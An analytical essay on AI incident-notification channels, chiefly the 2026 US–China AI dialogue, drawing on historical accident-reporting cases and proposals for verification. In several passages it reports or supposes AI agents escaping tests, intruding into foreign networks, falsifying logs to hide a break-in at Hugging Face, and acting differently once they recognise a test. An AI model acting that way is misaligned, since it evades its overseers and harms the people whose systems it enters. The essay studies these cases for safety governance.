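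The state that had the accident judges whether it must notify others, as under the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied any accident there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone's health, so Russia could have argued that it owed no notice even if the plant was the source.

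### When the accident itself is the secret

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential district. At least 66 people died. When the United States asked about the outbreak a year later, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet doctors later presented this explanation in detail to American scientists. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

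A short notice would not have helped Moscow keep its secret. The Soviet Union had promised under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, not to develop or produce such weapons, but was secretly doing so on a large scale. Reporting only that anthrax had escaped from a military site would have given away almost as much as a full report. The benefit would also have been small, since the spores threatened no other country and Washington was unlikely to mistake the outbreak for an attack. In the terms of the example, Moscow might have lost 12 by sending the notice and gained nothing.

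Members of the same convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual returns on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half have sent one, and some returns have been incomplete. Russia's 1992 account of the Soviet weapons programme, for example, did not satisfy the American and British governments. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, uses the convention's lack of verification to illustrate how fear of exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting. The United States cited a similar fear in 2001 when it rejected a draft protocol that included inspections, saying the protocol would put biodefence and business secrets at risk.

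Some returns are missing for reasons other than secrecy. Many members have little advanced biology to hide and few officials to fill in the forms. They fit the Chayeses' view that states often fail to meet their obligations because they lack capacity.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres from the border. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. Pakistan's armed forces tracked it and announced the incursion on the evening of 10 March. India acknowledged on 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident during routine maintenance.

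Here the theory seems to predict the wrong result. A call on the military hotline would have revealed almost nothing that Pakistan had not already seen on radar, and it might have prevented a war between two nuclear powers. Yet Pakistan complained that India had not informed it at once. India has not explained the delay. Its officers may have needed time to find out what had happened, or hoped that Pakistan would say nothing in public, or feared for their careers. An official who would be blamed for an accident may judge the risks of a call very differently from the government as a whole.

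The officers also had no agreement to guide them. India and Pakistan have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and of accidents with nuclear weapons, but neither duty covered a cruise missile without a warhead. If a rule had required a call within minutes of any missile crossing the border, the officers would not have had to decide whether to make one.

When India did report the accident, Pakistan did not accept its brief explanation or its internal inquiry, and asked for a joint investigation. India did not agree to one, though it dismissed three air force officers that August. Joint investigators would have seen how India stores and prepares one of its most important missiles. A short notice can therefore calm a crisis without convincing the rival that it has heard the whole truth.

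### Reporting between operators

Nuclear plant operators solved part of this problem by keeping governments out. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Its members, who include American, Russian and Chinese operators, send each other reports of events at their plants, and teams of engineers from other companies visit to review how a plant is run. They keep the results confidential, so an operator can admit a mistake without telling the press or a foreign ministry.

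The confidentiality that makes operators willing to report also stops outsiders from judging how well the system works. The system did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011. A power company in Georgia loses nothing when a Chinese plant runs more safely, whereas AI developers compete for customers worldwide.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* points to another method, used in aviation. European Union rules require airlines to report certain events and let staff report others voluntarily. Officials remove identifying details from the reports, and the rules protect people from punishment for honest mistakes they report. Removing these details works well where hundreds of airlines have similar problems. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a description of an unusual accident may identify the developer even without a name. The paper therefore warns against sorting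 reports into categories so narrow that a rare combination reveals the source.

### What an AI incident report would reveal

Suppose an experimental agent escapes a test and enters computer networks in the rival country. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an investigator would want the agent's activity log, details of the system and information about the tools it could use. These would show what the model can do, how its developer builds and tests such models, and how it got past the developer's security.

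The rival does not need most of this to protect itself, as the table shows.

| Part of the report | What it gives away | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent entered, and which networks | Very little | Yes, from its own records |
| Whether the activity has stopped | Very little | Partly, by watching its own networks |
| That it was an accident | Embarrassing, but no technical secret | Only indirectly |
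| Which company built the agent | Exposes the company to sanctions and bad publicity | Sometimes, by tracing where the traffic came from |
| How the agent got out | A security weakness, until someone repairs it | Not without access to the developer |
| What the model can do | The state of the developer's research | Only by testing the model |

The information that reveals the fewest secrets is mostly also the easiest to check, which helps an incident channel. The exception is the most important part of the notice, the statement that the event was an accident. A rival can't confirm this by looking at its own computers, because an agent that escaped can leave the same traces as one that someone sent.

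### Checking a claim without seeing everything

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes auditing today as a choice between disclosing everything and asking others to take one's word. The paper proposes an AI auditor that runs inside protected hardware, examines the private data, and gives only cryptographically signed true or false answers. Without reading a developer's logs, a rival could then ask whether they contain an instruction to attack a foreign network. This resembles the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. But the rival would have to trust the auditor and the hardware, and believe that the logs were real and complete.

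*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check what goes into and out of a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides would have to trust. If a developer had been recording fingerprints of this data before an accident, they might also help show that nobody had altered the logs afterwards. The paper does not address whether the declared work obeys any rules.

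A stronger aim is a zero-knowledge check, which confirms a claim without revealing anything else about the hidden data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies whether this is possible for the output of AI systems. It starts from discouraging earlier findings that there are limits on how quickly anyone can check some of these computations, even with no secrets to protect.

Inspectors could visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but suggests that governments can often make up for the gap by granting more access. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that rivals are least likely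 to accept that remedy. Bucknall and colleagues also warned that some checks could help a rival by uncovering properties of a model that nobody knew about.

A neutral body could look at the secrets and report only its conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns through inspections. But Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors shows why a government may not trust such a body to keep its secrets.

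Most of these proposals are for treaties that limit how states develop AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, describes six layers of checks on whether large-scale development and use follow agreed rules. An incident channel needs much less verification, because it only has to support a few statements about one event, and a government that doubts them can still take precautions.

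### Three ways a warning can fail

A government may not know about an accident, it may know and keep quiet, or it may report the accident and its rival may not believe it. If it learns of 60% of serious incidents, reports 80% of those, and convinces its rival 75% of the time, then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 36% of incidents would lead to a warning the rival believes. Reporting every incident it learns of would raise this to 45%. Learning of 90% of incidents would raise it to 54%, even if the government still reported only 80% of them.

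Not knowing that an accident has happened is a serious problem for AI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that signs of an incident may be scattered among the developer, the cloud provider and the companies that use the model, so no one sees all of them. Unlike other dangerous industries, AI also has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

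The definition of an incident can make this worse. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for deciding when other countries need to know. They found that a rule that waits for confirmed harm fails when a developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. If someone steals a model, the damage happens on computers that the developer can't observe. They recommend immediately escalating a short list of events, including theft of a model and loss of the developer's control over it, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. States must likewise notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

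A list like this also makes concealment harder to excuse, because a government can't claim that it was still assessing the harm. But if a government must report whatever it knows, it has some reason to avoid finding out what happened. That reason is weaker when less has to be reported, which is another argument for short notices. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

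If the rival doubts the notices, the sender needs a different remedy, which is to add details the rival can check. If the rival believes only a quarter of short notices, the sender gains 1.5 and loses 2 from each one, so it stops sending them. If it adds a list of the networks its agent entered and how the agent got in, it loses 1 more per notice, but the rival now believes three quarters of them. The sender then gains 4.5 and loses 3 from each notice, so it is worth sending them again.

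The list also helps show whether the government sent the agent on purpose. A government that did would lose its access to those networks by revealing them. If that access is worth 20 and a false assurance would gain it at most 8, it won't provide the list, so a government that does is probably telling the truth. But an attacker could still give up a few entry points and keep the best ones. And an honest government may not know everywhere its agent went, so if the rival later finds a network missing from the list, the omission will look like a lie.

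## The US–China AI incident channel as a current test

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel, after three years of on-and-off talks. Less than two months later, new American chip controls strained that agreement. Neither government has said publicly what a warning would contain, or whether it would list the networks an AI agent had entered.

### From Woodside to Manhattan

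The talks go back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and restored military communication channels. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI. The leaders authorised their officials to start work on one.

A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and soon changed the subject to export controls. The understanding on nuclear command followed that November, eleven days after Donald Trump won the election. It covered only one use of AI and did not set up an emergency line or office. Jake Sullivan urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue, but he found its view "far more laissez-faire", and the talks lapsed.

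Interest in an emergency channel returned in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. Officials quietly explored reviving the idea before Trump's state visit to China in May. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China in other fields, but that nobody had yet decided how formal it should be. A month earlier, a White House office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial" scale by training on their outputs, so the fear of accidents had not ended the rivalry.

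On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen, were excluded. The Chinese account of the day listed AI among the topics but did not address the proposal.

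### Two accounts of one agreement

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House released its account of the summit late on Friday, 25 September. Xinhua published China's version the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry added details the following Monday, and Global Times carried them.

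| | American account | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November, or before the end of it |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's report used "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in an emergency because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A government looking for an excuse could claim that a failure in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". The White House treats the two terms as synonyms, so the excuse is weak for now.

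The more important change concerned notification. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of certain events. Five days later, both sides promised a channel, but neither account of the agreement includes a promise to use it. The agreement is therefore closer to the 1963 hotline than to a duty to notify. Even the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement specified which kinds of event required a message.

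The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis dated the same Friday. The announcements that followed did little to change that, since each government wrote its own summary.

### What the channel still lacks

An incident channel needs a trigger, an office at each end, a deadline and a rule about what each side tells the other. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what information the two sides would exchange. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

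Several specialists have suggested which incidents might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. These triggers and Bessent's would cover different events.

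| Event | Bessent: a national security event | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent enters a Chinese company's network and does no damage | Unclear | Yes | No |
| An American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital by accident | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves steal an advanced model from its developer | Probably | No | Not until someone does harm with it |
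| An agent tries to escape a test and fails | Unclear | No | No |

The rival can usually check whether Triolo's trigger applied, because the intrusion leaves records on the rival's own computers. Taken literally, though, the trigger has odd results. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the July 2026 attack in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, another American company, and falsified logs to hide it. But it would not have had to tell Beijing about an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached an Australian government health data portal.

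Chan's trigger would spare both governments many small embarrassments, but it depends on confirmed harm, the rule that failed in the trials by Gomez and colleagues. The line would also go unused for long periods, so the offices would need routine tests to show that it was still staffed.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Only the first category plainly includes the failed escape. Attacks belong in a different kind of conversation, because a government that ordered one won't report it and a government that suffers one will want to accuse somebody. Sisson thought that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

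Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could be based in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The two leads are currently a treasury secretary and a vice-premier in charge of trade talks, and neither man's staff is an obvious recipient for an engineer's report about an escaped AI agent. A report sent to the wrong office can get lost, as Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch did after it reached the wrong ministry.

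The most demanding list of subjects for the November talks came from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account's views may reflect official thinking but don't commit the government. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. It then wanted them to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if a side fails to report. Finally, it called for a wider framework in which China would participate fully and other countries could take part.

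The account also argued that without notifications there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks were changing. That is a reason to report near misses as well as disasters. Its proposal was the only one of these to mention consequences for failing to report, which is surprising, since such a rule would bind Beijing too. A Chinese participant in the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to deal with specifics in November.

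Chan recommended a much more modest start. At a Brookings discussion in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and gradually add more. This is close to the short notice that each side would send in its own interest. Its weakness is that the sender chooses what to share, and the 1971 agreement shows how a government uses that choice when an accident is embarrassing.

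James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same meeting that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage. He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he preferred to work on standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges, for instance on how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape, or how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. These exchanges would help both countries prevent accidents, though some of the knowledge also helps a developer get better performance from its models.

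The agenda keeps growing. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange testing practices as well as create an alert channel. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri 2026). This is worth discussing but harder to agree on than an alert channel. If negotiators take up the larger subjects first, the channel may be delayed.

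### What each government would hear from its own developers

Existing rules in both countries go part of the way towards the domestic reporting duties that Triolo thought had to come first.

The most relevant rule in the United States is a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Several of the leading American developers are headquartered in the state. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to.

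The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case might qualify, but an agent that strayed into a Chinese company's network without hiding it and injured nobody probably would not.

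Timing is another problem. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the California duty applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from that discovery to report the incident, until 4 August, which was 22 days after the attack ended. Had the victim been Chinese, Beijing could have spent three weeks looking at an unexplained intrusion from American systems before the developer had to tell any American official.

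China's national cybersecurity rules require faster reporting, but they serve mainly to tell the authorities about damage to networks in China. Since November 2025, they have required operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents above a set level of seriousness within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content and illegal use, but they exempt systems that a company has not offered to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a model that misbehaved in a laboratory before release.

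On paper, neither set of rules reliably covers the event an incident channel most needs to cover: a domestic AI agent getting into the other country's networks without doing obvious harm. In practice, each government may know more than its rules provide for. Chinese officials have many informal ways to make a company disclose information, and OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. But public disclosure on a company's own schedule is a poor basis for a warning that has to arrive within hours.

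The rules may also improve first in California. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might move slowly and that the state could go ahead, building trust and institutions for others to copy. A state can help supply the facts by requiring companies to report to it, but it has no authority to run a crisis line to Beijing.

### The chip rule of November 2026

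On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that data centres outside the United States now need American approval to provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies, and that exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States.

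The restrictions affected a large share of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity would come from data centres rented abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The restrictions also strained a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls while China kept exporting critical minerals. Washington described the rule as closing loopholes, but Beijing did not accept that description.

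The new US restrictions on AI chips were a good test of whether China would tie AI safety to chips, as its delegation had tried to do in Geneva. The two governments were expecting to hold an AI session that same month. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November "if the US persists" but also asked to resolve the matter through consultation.

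The leaders met as planned on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention the incident channel. The next day, on American television, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Neither side therefore has a text to hold the other to.

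China then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It had paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, and the ban would have resumed if Beijing had done nothing. On 24 November, Beijing extended the pause. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*) that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that Beijing had "many options" for later. Xi also has his own reasons to want calm, including a leadership congress due in 2027.

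China's restraint makes November 2026 a weaker test than it first appears. When Beijing retaliated in August 2022, its choice of which measures to cut and which to spare showed something about how it valued each one. Because it did not retaliate in November 2026, outsiders learned little about whether it would have cut the AI talks if it had.

Suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to link AI safety to chips or to treat them separately. If Beijing retaliates, the chance that it cancels the AI talks is 60% if it links the two issues and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance of any retaliation was only 20%. The talks then survive with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88 if Beijing links the issues and 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 if it doesn't. Their survival therefore raises the observer's confidence that Beijing doesn't link the issues from 50% to just 53%. If Beijing had retaliated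 without cancelling the talks, that confidence would have risen to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%.

Military contacts continued that week. The two navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 maritime agreement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and reviewed how well each had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China had cancelled meetings under the same agreement in 2022. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

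However, progress on a new memorandum to prevent military accidents has been slow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that officials in the US administration disagreed about it. Disagreement within the US government can delay a measure as much as a Chinese refusal, which is what writers on these channels usually worry about. Bessent had also publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played down their differences after Shenzhen.

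### The session planned for 27 November

The United States and China had both promised to hold another session of the dialogue in November. The only report that gives a date is *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article of 21 November. It said the two sides had formally confirmed a session on the 27th, but it named no official.

As of 4 December 2026, there was no reliable public report that the session had taken place or produced any result. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session without announcing it. In September, China's Commerce Ministry told reporters about the first AI session the day after that round of talks ended. A week of silence this time makes it somewhat more likely that the session was delayed or produced little, but a ministry can have many reasons for saying nothing. On 4 December, He Lifeng praised the trade talks to a visiting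 American executive, but the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) did not report him mentioning AI.

Even a successful session would not have proved that a working channel existed. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent still described the direct line as something the two countries would create. Nobody has announced an office, a test message or a first call. The channel therefore doesn't yet fit any of the four outcomes set out at the start, since even an agreement that is in force but unused requires a channel the two countries could use.

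### A dialogue inside the trade talks

China's Commerce Ministry places the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, led by the two heads of the trade talks. The first session was part of the eighth round of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the existing truce.

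This arrangement has helped so far. Bessent and He meet often, both can reach their presidents, and neither had to persuade a suspicious ministry to open new talks. Chan stressed how much it matters that Beijing's leaders have approved an official dialogue. As long as China wants the truce, it has a reason not to disrupt the AI talks tied to it.

But the truce that supports the dialogue is short. It was due to end on 10 November and has been extended only into January 2027. If the two governments kept extending it by two months at a time, and each extension had a 95% chance of success, the truce would have a 0.95⁶, or 74%, chance of lasting a year. As in the earlier example of linked bargains, the end of the truce could also end the AI talks, unless the governments chose to move them elsewhere.

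The two governments could also separate the incident channel from the trade truce in advance. A channel with its own short text, run by technical staff who are not involved in tariff negotiations, could survive the end of the truce, as Russia's launch notices survived the suspension of New START. Nothing public suggests that the two governments have started doing this. China's Foreign Ministry has said only that it is willing to continue exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

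### How the three views have fared

The view that shared danger sustains cooperation explains the timing best. Talks failed in Geneva while Beijing thought the danger abstract, and they resumed after one model frightened both governments. Xi's appeal for coordination on AI safety three days after the chip rule also fits this view, though a summit statement commits him to little. The slow progress since September fits less well. Two governments that urgently feared an accident could have named a contact office and agreed on a one-page notice within weeks. They may have done so privately, but Bessent's description of the line in November suggests they had not.

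The competition has continued at full strength, as people who think strategic goals override safety would have predicted. After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that access to computing power abroad "has been curtailed". On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", and Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and are trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. This is also consistent with the first view, which does not predict that a hotline would end a race.

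The two views differ on whether Beijing would hold back the AI talks to win concessions on chips. There is no public sign that it has, which counts slightly against the second view. The timing of the agreement also counts slightly against it, because a closer race should make each government more reluctant to help the other, yet they agreed to the dialogue while the gap was narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% early in the year. But the two governments have agreed only to talk. Relative gains would matter most when one side had to send a warning that exposed something valuable, and as far as is publicly known, neither has yet been asked to do so.

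The design view is hard to test on the AI channel because negotiators haven't finished designing it. The maritime meetings offer a small comparison. China cancelled them in 2022 and hosted them in 2026, although their schedule, subject and military staff were much the same in both years. Politics made the difference, which counts against the idea that good procedure protects a measure. The design view is more useful for predicting how the AI channel could fail. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese network tomorrow, an official who wanted to warn Beijing would have no agreed form of message and no published rule on whether the event was serious enough to report.

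Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. Another joint call for human control of AI would add little to what they said in Shenzhen. The names of two offices and the date of a first test message would be better evidence that the channel exists.
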